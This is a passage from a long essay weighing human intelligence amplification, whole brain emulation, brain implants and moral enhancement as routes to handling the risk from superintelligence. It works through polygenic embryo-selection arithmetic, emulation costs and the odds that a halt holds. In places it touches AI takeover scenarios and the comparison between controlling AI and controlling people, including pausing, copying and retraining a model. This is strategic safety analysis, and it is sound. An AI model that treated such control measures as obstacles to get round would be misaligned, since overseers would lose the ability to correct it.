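Either step can be disputed. A slightly less intelligent humanity might take centuries to build superintelligence, or never build it, so someone who shares Muehlhauser's preference for slow progress could answer yes to the opening question. Benson-Tilsen's objection to the other step is that laws, professional norms and habits of persuasion have adapted to people as they are, and so has whatever ability society has to restrain dangerous technologies. If so, the present level of intelligence is special for a reason,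 and a fast change in either direction would do damage.

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes take more ideas to achieve than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, it is easier to build an AI of some kind than one that benefits people. A researcher who only wants to make AI powerful can keep trying after failures, whereas someone who wants to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt and has to work out most of the answer beforehand. Nobody currently knows how to align a superintelligence, or how to persuade nearly everyone not to build one for a century. He concludes that extra brainpower would help most with problems where ideas are scarcest.

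In the second essay, Benson-Tilsen argues that a larger supply of fairly clever people would speed up capability research more than alignment research. Research on making AI more capable offers many experiments, quick feedback, and tricks that can be combined, so a thousand extra researchers can work side by side. Alignment research offers fewer places to start. Progress often consists of learning why a whole class of solutions can't work, and a newcomer has to absorb most of those lessons before contributing anything. He compares it to the P versus NP problem in computer science, where mathematicians have proved that several natural styles of proof must fail. Alignment would therefore gain mainly from a few people of extraordinary ability. If he is right, the size of the enhancement matters a great deal, and a small improvement spread over many children could make things worse.

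More talent could go to two kinds of AI research, which Benson-Tilsen calls Red and Blue. Red research runs ideas that already work at enormous scale. It attracts people with money and status, but it needs large data centres, which governments can find and regulate. Blue research is speculative and theoretical, and a few people can do it on ordinary computers. He expects intelligence amplification to speed up Blue research more than most other work, because it is limited by a lack of new ideas.

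This is a problem for a plan that starts with a halt, because the enhanced generation that is supposed to make the halt worthwhile could make it harder to maintain. Inspectors could count chips and watch power stations, but they would find it much harder to stop a small group from discovering a method that needs hardly any chips. Benson-Tilsen also expects amplification to speed up regulation only a little, since regulation depends on persuasion and negotiation, and mostly on adults who are already alive and won't become much cleverer. He suspects that, as with tax evasion or film piracy, there is a threshold beyond which enforcers can't keep up with evaders.

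Benson-Tilsen replies to objections of this kind that if society steers its brightest people into dangerous work, that is a serious problem which will also take brainpower to solve. This is somewhat convincing over the long run but much less so over a few decades, because enhanced children would choose careers before they had any chance to reform society, and AI companies pay very well.

His stronger argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares also make, is that millions of human geniuses already producing cures would weaken the excuse for rushing. But he notes that AI companies might speed up if they expected enhanced people to replace them or shut them down, and that a government might do the same if a rival state had an amplification programme and wouldn't share it.

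His hope that cleverer heads of AI laboratories would see the danger and stop is harder to defend. Dario Amodei already sees the danger and has not stopped. A commenter on the second essay reckoned that some 11 million people have IQs above 145 and observed that almost none of them work on the risk from AI, even now that everyone has heard of it. Another reader thought the number much too high, but the observation doesn't depend on the exact count. It suggests that good strategic judgement has surprisingly little to do with IQ. (That cleverness might outrun morality is a related worry, with a literature of its own.)

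### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only method already on sale for raising a child's expected intelligence. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. Parents can then ask the clinic to implant the embryo with the highest score.

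The expected benefit follows from a short formula:

gain in IQ points = E(n) × 15 × r / √2

Here E(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The score's accuracy, r, is how many standard deviations the trait rises for each standard deviation of the score among siblings. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings differing less genetically than strangers do.

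In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed, in effect, that scientists would one day measure all of the ordinary inherited influence on intelligence, which they put at half of its variation. If so, selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points. The genetic scores available at the time were far weaker, so the calculation described a possible future.

Polygenic scores have since improved, although people disagree about how much more they can improve. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay by a geneticist, assumes that an ideal score could explain at most 14% of IQ variation within families. It calculates from this that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about six IQ points, and it describes ten healthy embryos as optimistic. It also notes that when someone takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results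 differ by eight points on average.

The most accurate published score so far appears in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). The researchers tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Each standard deviation of the score went with 0.355 standard deviations of measured reasoning ability, which corresponds to about 12.6% of the variation. But the Biobank test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so it measures intelligence with a lot of noise. After correcting for the noise and combining the result with one from American children, the researchers arrived at 0.448, or about 20%. The formula gives these gains:

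| Share of variation the score explains | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6% (2026 study, test results as measured) | 4.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| 14% (the sceptic's ceiling) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 20% (2026 study, corrected for noise) | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 50% (the 2014 assumption) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Most of the gap between them comes from the correction for noisy tests, which is reasonable in principle because an embryo's genes affect the child's actual ability, not the error in measuring it. The researchers keep the recipe for their score secret because it is part of a commercial product, and one of the journal's three reviewers wanted to reject the paper over this secrecy. They repeated their analysis with a score built from public data and report that their main conclusions held. The score works less well for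 people whose ancestors did not come from Europe. In American children, it kept 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans.

The startup Herasight advertises a gain of six IQ points from choosing among five embryos, and up to nine in better conditions, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten with declared conflicts of interest. The lower figure is close to what the formula gives.

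If everyone in a large group gained six IQ points, the share scoring above 145 would rise from about 135 in 100,000 to about 466. But only 2 or 3% of American babies come from IVF, and embryo selection produces more people of a kind the world already has. Choosing the best of ten embryos would produce an Einstein only by luck. By Benson-Tilsen's reasoning, such a modest increase does more for capability research than for alignment.

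### Editing genes and repeating the selection

To go further, biologists would have to select repeatedly or rewrite DNA directly. To select repeatedly, a laboratory would pick the embryos with the best scores, turn cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and pick again. Each round would take months, whereas a human generation takes decades. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points. The difficult part is making eggs and sperm from other cells, which scientists have done in mice but not yet in humans.

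Multiplex editing would change many genetic variants in one cell. Each variant has a tiny effect on intelligence, so a large gain would take many edits, and every edit risks damage elsewhere in the genome. The gene-editing tool CRISPR can't yet make that many edits at once reliably enough. The best-known recent paper on editing many variants in embryos, by Peter Visscher and colleagues in 2025, is about disease, not intelligence.

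In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen calculates that repeated selection could raise the score by ten standard deviations, and that this would take very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work. Existing scores explained more than 12% of the variation in IQ, so raising the score by one standard deviation raises expected IQ by at least a third of a standard deviation. The child would therefore gain more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 IQ points. Using the 2026 sibling result instead, even without the correction for noise, would give about 53 points.

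Both figures assume that a linear trend continues far beyond the data. Nobody alive has a score ten standard deviations above average, and variants that each help a little in ordinary people may interfere with one another when one person carries nearly all of them. This estimate also falls short of his goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. An average child who gained 50 points would have an IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 already has. Surpassing Einstein would require exceptional parents, a much larger gain, or both.

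Benson-Tilsen thinks scientists already know enough about which genomes to aim for, and that making cells with those genomes is probably not very hard. He sees the main obstacle as epigenetic. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes an embryo switches on and when, and an engineered cell needs the right marks for a healthy child to grow from it. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this in humans.

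### Enhancing adults

A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and an adult could consent to it. The most direct proposal is to edit the same genetic variants into an adult's brain cells. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate of the maximum gain is two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points, which would still turn a very good scientist into an exceptional one. But many of the relevant genes act while the brain is developing, and some periods of learning have closed permanently by adulthood. Existing gene editors also damage DNA, and doctors have no good way to deliver them to most brain cells.

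Other ideas are more speculative. Surgeons might transplant a hundred million or more laboratory-grown neurons into a brain and hope that they form useful connections. Biologists might find signalling molecules that restore a childlike capacity for learning in adults. Electrodes might link distant brain areas, or two people's brains, though implants raise separate questions that belong with brain emulation. Benson-Tilsen dismisses drugs, brain training and better sleep as far too weak for the purpose.

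With genetic selection, researchers can estimate a genome's effect on intelligence before making a child with it, because millions of people with different genes have already taken intelligence tests. No comparable data exist for new treatments meant to enhance adult brains. Animal tests would reveal little about how a treatment affects abilities such as philosophical reasoning, so someone would have to try it without that evidence. A safe adult treatment could make the plan much quicker, but nobody can responsibly set a date for one.

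### Would enhanced people stay on humanity's side?

In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that even a successful enhancement programme would fail to solve the problem. He imagines large numbers of enhanced people taking over science and the economy. Everyone else would come to depend on their decisions, much as people might come to depend on AI. A trillion dollars a year, about what companies spend on data centres, would pay for ten million enhanced children at $100,000 each.

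He then argues that an engineer can pause an AI, copy it, restore an earlier version, read traces of its reasoning and retrain it after it misbehaves, but nobody can do these things to a person. Each child might also turn out badly in a different way, and an experiment on how genes affect character takes about 20 years to produce results. If a tenth of a cohort became brilliant sociopaths, there would be no clear way to deal with them. Millidge also denies that humans have special access to human values. He thinks people pass these values on mainly through language and culture, which a language model can learn from too.

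Yudkowsky and Soares want a much smaller project, a team of researchers enhanced only as far as the problem requires. They would enhance people slowly, start with visibly kind people and put them in well-designed institutions. They admit that such a team might try to seize power, but consider that risk familiar and tractable. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply to Millidge, adds that even if enhanced people did take over, the future would still be human.

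Millidge is right about the tools he lists, but being able to inspect and edit AI helps only if people know what to look for. They know a great deal about how ordinary humans behave, and someone with an IQ of 170 is still ordinary in most respects. His objection is stronger against the society that adds ten million enhanced people a year than against a small team. It also applies to some extent to Benson-Tilsen's version, in which any parents can use the technology and nobody selects the children for kindness.

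### The wait for a new generation

Suppose a couple uses the best available embryo selection and has a child in 2029. The child will turn 25 in 2054. A prodigy might start serious work in 2049, since von Neumann was doing serious mathematics by about 20. But this child's IQ will probably be only a few points higher than an unselected sibling's would have been.

Stronger methods would take longer. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's second essay, one participant guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make them technically possible in five to ten years. If that work started in 2026, the first children would be born around 2032 to 2037 and turn 25 around 2057 to 2062. Millidge expects it to take 15 to 30 years before anyone can use the technology on a large scale, so the first children would turn 25 between about 2066 and 2081. Another participant expected cautious doctors to wait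 for one lightly modified generation to grow up before trying anything bolder, and guessed 50 years. The alignment work would only start after these waits, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to allow years or decades for it.

The three-year period in Paul Christiano's warning of an AI takeover ends at the close of 2029, when the child in the example would be a baby. The plan therefore makes sense only if governments can hold AI back for most of a lifetime. Even a halt with only a 2% chance of breaking down each year might not last long enough. It would have about a 58% chance of lasting the 27 years from 2027 to 2054, and a 45% chance of lasting 40 years.

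Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. In *New cause area* (2026), where he makes this objection and asks effective altruists to fund the work, he argues that a solution in 40 years is better than one in 50. He guesses that the earlier date would reduce existential risk by about one percentage point, even for someone who thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive within 15 years.

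A simple calculation reproduces this guess. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already, and an even chance of arriving within 15 years. It then has about a 5.8% chance of arriving between 40 and 50 years from now, when having enhancement ten years earlier would help. If enhanced people would prevent a catastrophe in one in five such cases, speeding up the work by ten years lowers the risk by about 1.2 percentage points. The benefit shrinks quickly if AGI is expected sooner. With an even chance of AGI within five years, the reduction is only about 0.06 points. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade*, an earlier online post about enhancement, similarly argued that genetic engineering takes decades to have an effect, so it matters only if AGI is a long way off.

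A long halt would again make it valuable to have the enhanced generation ready sooner. At the same 2% yearly chance of breakdown, having it ready in 40 years instead of 50 would raise the chance that the halt lasts long enough from 36% to 45%, if that generation could then finish the job at once. So the value of funding this biology today depends heavily on how likely one thinks a halt is.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI carefully targeted at biotechnology could also speed up the biology. A system that predicted the effects of gene edits or found the right chemical marks for an egg cell would remove real obstacles. If it cut Millidge's 15 to 30 years to five, the first enhanced children would turn 25 in about 2057. AI can't make children grow up faster, so the minimum wait remains around two decades unless a treatment for adults works. Governments would also need to allow biological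 AI during the halt while forbidding general AI, and to prevent biological AI from being used to design pathogens.

A commenter on *New cause area* proposed reversing the order by building a safe, aligned AI first and letting it develop enhancement faster and more safely than people could. Benson-Tilsen answered that alignment is nowhere near on track, and that an extra dollar does more good supporting human amplification or a ban on AGI research than supporting alignment research. He may be right about the ban. But money for amplification provides little protection in the next 20 years unless the ban also succeeds, whereas better tests and controls could reduce the danger from AI systems that companies are deploying now. Someone who already expects a long halt to AGI research has good reason to fund the missing steps in egg and sperm biology. Without a halt, other people would have settled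 the alignment problem, well or badly, long before the enhanced children were old enough to work on it.

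## Brain emulations and brain implants before superintelligence

Copying an adult's mind into a computer would avoid the twenty-year wait for enhanced children to grow up. Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it as software. A good enough copy would have the original person's memories and desires. Its owners could run it faster on better computers, or run a thousand copies at once. Some of the people most worried about AI once hoped that the first machine to think as well as a person would be a copied human, because they trusted that more than a program built from scratch.

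The field still starts from the roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the causal processes behind them, down to a chosen level of detail. For instance, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

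### How to copy a brain

To emulate a brain, researchers would need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and equations that relate the two. To make the map, they chemically preserve a dead brain, destroy it by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which.

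A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs or how quickly it recovers after firing. Researchers estimate both from recordings of living brains, made with electrodes or with proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They write an equation for each neuron and adjust its parameters until the model's activity resembles the recordings. The equation can be as simple as a rule for adding up inputs and firing at a threshold, or it can track charged particles flowing through the cell's membrane.

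The model also has to change as it runs. A living brain continually strengthens, weakens and rebuilds its connections, and an emulation that couldn't do this would be unable to learn or form lasting memories. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* lists this ability among the minimum requirements, along with hormones and some non-neuronal cells, and no existing model meets all of them.

In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model that used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When the researchers fed simulated sugar signals to the model's taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a real fly that is about to feed. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

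Emulating a brain is limited more by missing data about real brains than by the number of neurons a computer can simulate. Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run AI models). The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. But the researchers had estimated the wiring from an MRI scan too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. By the 2025 report's definition, the result is not an emulation of any person's brain. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, nobody has yet recorded all of them at once. The best recordings capture about half, and only while the worm is held still.

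### Why a copied human looked safer

Anna Salamon reported in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) that, in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop on the future of AI, the vast majority of participants expected emulation to be a safer route to AGI. She and Carl Shulman argued that people can design safeguards for emulations before the first one exists because they know roughly what humans are like, and that this is much harder to do for an AI whose nature they can't predict.

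In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on the same research, Salamon also argues that emulations could give researchers more time to make AI safe. Suppose one project is four years ahead of its nearest rival, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it copies its researchers and runs them at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand subjective years to work out how to build AI safely. The emulated researchers would also speed up as computers did, so computers would no longer seem to them to get faster, and they could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing.

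This argument depends mainly on the thousandfold speed-up, and present hardware is far too slow to provide it. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, a four-year lead would allow about 12 days of thinking. At five times human speed it would allow 20 years, which is still less time than Luke Muehlhauser thought ordinary researchers would need. The project could instead run many copies at once. But alignment research may depend on a few people following long chains of thought, and if so, running more copies of a researcher would help much less than running one faster.

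Salamon also describes some uglier advantages. An employer could save a copy of a worker at a moment of peak productivity and restart it whenever its mood changed. The employer could also test the same person repeatedly in a controlled role until it could predict that person's behaviour. Salamon expects moral objections might prevent this, and they should, because a faithful copy of a person may well suffer. Giving up these practices would remove some of the control that made emulation look safe, though emulations might still cooperate more easily than humans and take a longer view.

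In 2014 Anders Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley gave another reason to want emulation early. If the first emulations ran on slow computers, they would change the world gradually, giving people time to respond. With less confidence, they also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because the first emulations would then include more people. They thought the danger depended heavily on computer security. Emulation would be fairly safe if owners could protect their computing power, but if thieves could easily take it over, whoever stole the most could run the largest population of digital workers or soldiers.

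### Bostrom's doubts about the three benefits

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considered three ways emulation might be safer than AI and found a difficulty with each. One is that people already understand how human minds perform. That is true of an unmodified copy, but people would soon want to improve the copies, and nobody knows how an altered human mind would behave. Engineers might also design an AI that, unlike the brain, is easy to understand.

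Another benefit is that emulations would inherit human values, though Bostrom points out that copying someone's values may take a more exact emulation than copying their ability to do useful work. A company might therefore stop improving its emulations once they were good enough to sell, even if they could not yet be trusted. Small changes in brain chemistry, such as those from three glasses of wine, can alter a person's judgement, and an emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might be in a similar state all the time. Even perfect copies might misuse power, since humans are often cruel and few have handled great power well.

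Emulations' values could also drift after a good start. At a 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford applied evolutionary theory to the problem. Emulations that copied themselves eagerly would become more common than those that didn't, so the population's values would come to depend on what the environment rewarded. A society could try to reward cooperation with ordinary humans, but it would have to do so from the beginning and continue as the emulations came to outnumber the people who made the rules.

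The last of the three benefits is a slower transition, since emulations might be less efficient than AI and might be faster or more numerous than humans but no cleverer. Bostrom was not sure the transition would be slower. If it were, people would have a better chance to keep control, but several rival groups would also have time to reach the same level, and he thought a world with many competing powers would probably be worse. His view is hard to reconcile with Sandberg and Eckersley's preference for gradual change. They disagree partly about whether a single group with overwhelming power is more dangerous than several competing groups.

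### Facing AI afterwards

An emulated researcher can still build an AI, probably sooner than a human can. Salamon therefore calls emulation an unstable state, which ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to AI research. It is worth having only if it improves the odds of a good outcome. Bostrom describes the same problem as a second transition, because humanity would have to survive the arrival of emulations and then that of superintelligent AI.

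He gave several reasons why AI might be less dangerous in such a world. Society would already contain many fast digital minds, so a new AI would stand out less and have a smaller advantage over those trying to control it. Enhanced emulations might be better at solving the control problem. The group that led in emulation might also extend its lead and be able to develop AI without much interference. He thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer but was unsure whether it would still help once the later transition was counted.

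Suppose that building superintelligence directly carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, as in the nanotechnology example. Suppose also that developing emulations first carries a 5% risk, but that their help then lowers the risk from AI to 10%. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, compared with 80% if superintelligence is built directly. But if emulations lower the AI risk only to 16%, the chance is slightly below 80%, and developing them first is worse than building superintelligence directly.

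This comparison assumes that people who set out to build an emulation would get one. Bostrom worried that they would get brain-inspired AI first. To emulate a brain, researchers have to find out how neurons compute and learn, and an AI company could use those discoveries without scanning anybody. The resulting AI would use some of the brain's methods but have no human's values, and its makers might not understand it well. Salamon raised the same problem. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and models of neurons, and all three also speed up brain-like AI.

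If such an AI carried a 30% risk, aiming for emulation and getting the by-product instead would leave a 70% chance of survival. With the other numbers unchanged, a push for emulation would improve on the original 80% chance only if emulation came first at least 65% of the time.

The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, held a two-day workshop on these questions after a conference in 2011. According to its report, brain-inspired AI would probably come before emulation, and there was about a 14% chance of a good outcome if somebody built an AI from scratch first. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, an online discussion of the report, quotes its conclusion that, despite those odds, humanity "should not accelerate" the technologies needed for emulation, mainly because work on them would bring machine superintelligence sooner. A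 reader asked whether the same argument meant that humanity should not accelerate AI either, and a reply confirmed that it did.

One participant in the discussion doubted that brain-inspired AI would come so easily, since knowing how a neuron works isn't enough to assemble billions of them into a mind. Another answered that evolution has already made neurons suitable for thinking, and that the brain is a working example to copy. They also disagreed about what would happen after emulation succeeded. Emulated safety researchers would have more time, but so would emulated researchers rushing to build AI. Safety would gain only if careful people controlled more of the emulations, or if extra thinking time did more to make AI safe than to make it powerful.

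*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a stronger version of the objection about by-products. It accepts that a finished emulation would be at least mostly aligned, but argues that research towards one is very harmful because partial progress speeds up AI.

This objection was stronger in 2011 than it is now. AI companies built today's most capable models by training very large artificial networks on text and feedback, with little use of brain scans. They also have far more money and people than the neuroscientists who work on emulation, so an extra discovery about fly neurons is unlikely to bring superintelligence much closer. But if emulation research does little to speed up AI, that is mainly because AI is so far ahead, which also makes emulation less likely to arrive first.

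### Attempts to speed emulation up

In May 2023 the Foresight Institute invited thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to consider whether emulation could overtake AGI. Its report, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), says the plan can work only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed emulation up considerably, and the extra speed does not create other serious risks.

Estimates varied widely. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human within five years and thought scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University objected that earlier speakers had overlooked glial cells, which support neurons and may also take part in the brain's computation. Nobody has good models of what these cells do.

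The participants then voted on projects, and the top three received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. The first grant went towards another workshop, whose participants would write a survey of brain-imaging methods. The second paid somebody to plan an experiment that would upload the smallest possible set of neurons and check whether a memory had survived. The third was for a chart of how brain implants might reduce the danger from AI. Grants of this size can start a collaboration, but they can't change which of two technologies arrives first.

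A year later more than sixty people met in Berkeley. They considered four approaches, and Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, recorded their guesses about cost and time:

| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation of a human brain | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Rougher human model, trained on brain recordings and behaviour | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
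| Brain implants | over $1 billion | over 5 years |
| AI with social traits borrowed from neuroscience | $1 million | 3 years |

The participants did not all agree on these figures, and Rao calls them ballpark estimates. The group that discussed rougher models estimated up to 20 years for a comprehensive model of a human. These models leave out most of the brain's wiring and learn to predict what a brain or an animal will do next. They would be cheaper, but they are more like the diary-trained language model than a true emulation. The argument that a copy inherits human values is weakest for these models, because a system can learn to predict kind behaviour without being kind.

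Foresight also announced a $1 million prize for a rough emulation of a mouse brain and proposed a $20 million fund for grants and a grand prize. These sums are larger, but still about one per cent of what the participants thought a human emulation would cost.

### Timing and cost in 2026

Niccolò Zanichelli, Isaak Freeman and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Zanichelli and Freeman were also in the Berkeley group on detailed emulation, which expected human data within 5 to 15 years. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, later gave a more cautious estimate. If researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

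Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the end of the century. The cost is uncertain too. Scaling his mouse estimate to a human at present prices gives about $100 billion for the first wiring map alone, so "tens of billions" for a whole emulation assumes that prices will fall.

The cost of mapping brains has fallen quickly. Mapping each neuron of the first worm cost about $16,500 in the 1980s, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. Researchers have learned to swell brain tissue to about twenty times its size, so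 that ordinary light microscopes can show its smallest connections. They can also mark neurons with distinct colours, and Google has software that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. But to map a human brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent.

AI helped with that progress and will probably help more, but Schons doubts that it will shorten the whole project as much as it has shortened some parts. Somebody still has to grow, preserve, cut, stain and photograph tissue. Chemistry limits how fast those steps can go, and many of them have to happen in order. A staining mistake may be noticed only when the finished model behaves strangely, and by then the original brain no longer exists. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the main barrier as the lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

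Schons expects researchers to build the first human emulation by combining data from many brains, which would produce a generic human mind without any individual's memories and personality. The safety plan was to copy people whom others had good reason to trust, but a mind combined from many people would have no record of behaving well. Schons first took up emulation as a way to reduce the danger from AI, and has since become less certain that it would work because AI is advancing so fast.

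Running an emulation would also be expensive. Schons estimates that a human brain model made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs, which would cost $40,000 an hour at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That is 200 times as much as a human expert who charges $200 an hour, even if the emulation ran at full human speed. Schons expects it to run slower, because the chips would spend most of their time moving data. At the same rental price, simulating one hour of brain activity at the speed of the Fudan simulation would cost about $3.4 million. More realistic neurons would raise the cost, but better software could lower it, since most neurons are silent at any given moment and a program need not keep recalculating them.

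So there is little reason left to pursue the original plan unless something slows AI. Bostrom thought promoting emulation made most sense for someone who expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. As of December 2026, the optimistic date for a human emulation is about two decades away, far longer than the three years in Christiano's warning. Foresight's first condition, that AGI not be extremely close, looks doubtful.

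### What a pause would change

Salamon mentioned another possible order, in which a partly controlled AGI helps build emulations, which then help build something safer. The AGI could do the analysis and design the experiments very quickly, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and for microscopes to scan the tissue. Trying the method on a human before it had worked on a mouse would also be reckless. The whole process might take a year or more, during which everyone would have to refrain from building a more powerful AI.

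Money spent on emulation today might do little even if governments pause further AI development once AGI arrives. Suppose an emulation would take another 12 months to finish at that point, and the pause has a 5% chance of collapsing each month. The pause would then have a 54% chance of lasting long enough. If spending $100 million now would save one month, that chance would rise by about 2.8 percentage points, to 57%.

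That gain matters only if there is a pause and emulations turn out to be useful. If each has a 10% chance, and useful emulations would lower existential risk by ten percentage points, the $100 million reduces that risk by about one part in 35,000. The estimate of a month saved may also be too high, since an AGI could probably redo much of the earlier work better.

The result depends mostly on the political assumption and on the usefulness of emulations. If a pause is 50% likely, the reduction is about one in 7,000. If emulations also have a 50% chance of being useful, it is about one in 1,400. Faster research helps most when the pause is likely to last about as long as the work takes. Saving a month achieves nothing if the pause is certain to hold, because the emulations will be ready in time anyway, or if it is certain to collapse within weeks, because they will still be too late.

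A halt that began before AGI, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, would make the case for emulation much stronger. If a halt starting in 2027 had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 65% chance of lasting until 2048, around Schons's date for the first human emulation. If heavy investment brought that date forward by five years, the halt would have a 72% chance of lasting until then. On optimistic estimates for both, emulations would arrive about a decade before the first strongly enhanced children turned 25. Someone who expects a long halt could reasonably fund work on flies, fish and mice now, since success there would show which details of a brain an emulation needs.

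### Implants and the hope of keeping pace

Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink in 2016, proposes connecting living brains to computers. He has argued that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like its pets. He attributes part of this problem to how slowly people exchange information with machines, often by tapping a screen with their thumbs, and thinks a fast enough connection would let them merge with AI and share in what it does. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* expresses a similar hope that such devices could help people collaborate or compete with AI systems.

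Brain implants are medical devices that already help patients. Neuralink's first patient, a man paralysed below the shoulders, received one in January 2024 and learned to move a cursor by thinking. He reached about 8 bits per second on the company's test of cursor control, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. By early 2026 the company had enrolled about 20 people in its trials. Synchron, a competitor, connected a trial participant's implant to one of OpenAI's models so that the participant could choose replies without typing. Implants are a great gain for people who can't use their hands, but a mouse is still slightly faster for those who can, and it doesn't require surgery.

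Neuralink's device has 64 threads of electrodes. According to Schons, implants of this kind usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, or about one in every 86 million in the brain. More electrodes would help, but inserting each thread damages some tissue. Sending information into the brain is even harder than recording from it. At the Berkeley workshop, E.J. Chichilnisky of Stanford described current retinal implants as ineffective because the retina contains many types of cell that send different signals. The retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system, and engineers can't yet use it to give blind people good sight, so they are a long way from implants that give people new ideas.

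A faster connection between brain and computer would not make a person think faster. Language models already write faster than anyone can read, and readers also need time to understand and judge the text. They would still have to do most of that work if an implant delivered the text directly to the brain. To keep pace with a superintelligence, people would have to let the machine do more and more of the thinking, and it is unclear in what sense the people themselves would then be keeping pace.

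Timing is also a problem. Rao describes implants as an expensive, slow and risky route to aligned AI, and the workshop's estimate of more than five years and more than $1 billion covered developing the technology but not giving it to billions of people. Juan Benet of the company Protocol Labs expected transformative implants within three decades. On either estimate, probably hardly anyone would have an implant by the time the first superintelligence was built.

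Giving everyone a direct connection to AI would not align the AI. Jan Kirchner, then at OpenAI, warned the workshop that people with such connections might still be in danger. An implant would give an unsafe AI another way to reach people, who can already benefit from a safe one through a screen. Janis Hesse of the University of California, Berkeley, told the same workshop that his team had used electrical stimulation to create hallucinated perceptions. A device that could do this reliably would be a serious target for hackers, and a patient couldn't easily remove it if it were hacked. Its maker could also alter what the patient saw with a software update.

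## Moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement, or making people cleverer, may not do more good than harm overall unless people also become morally better. They called for moral enhancement, which means changing human biology or psychology so that people act better, and wanted it to come before cognitive enhancement or at least keep pace with it. Education and upbringing count as moral enhancement, but Persson and Savulescu doubt that these are enough and also want research into drugs and genetic changes.

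The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims in which their paper sums up the argument. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
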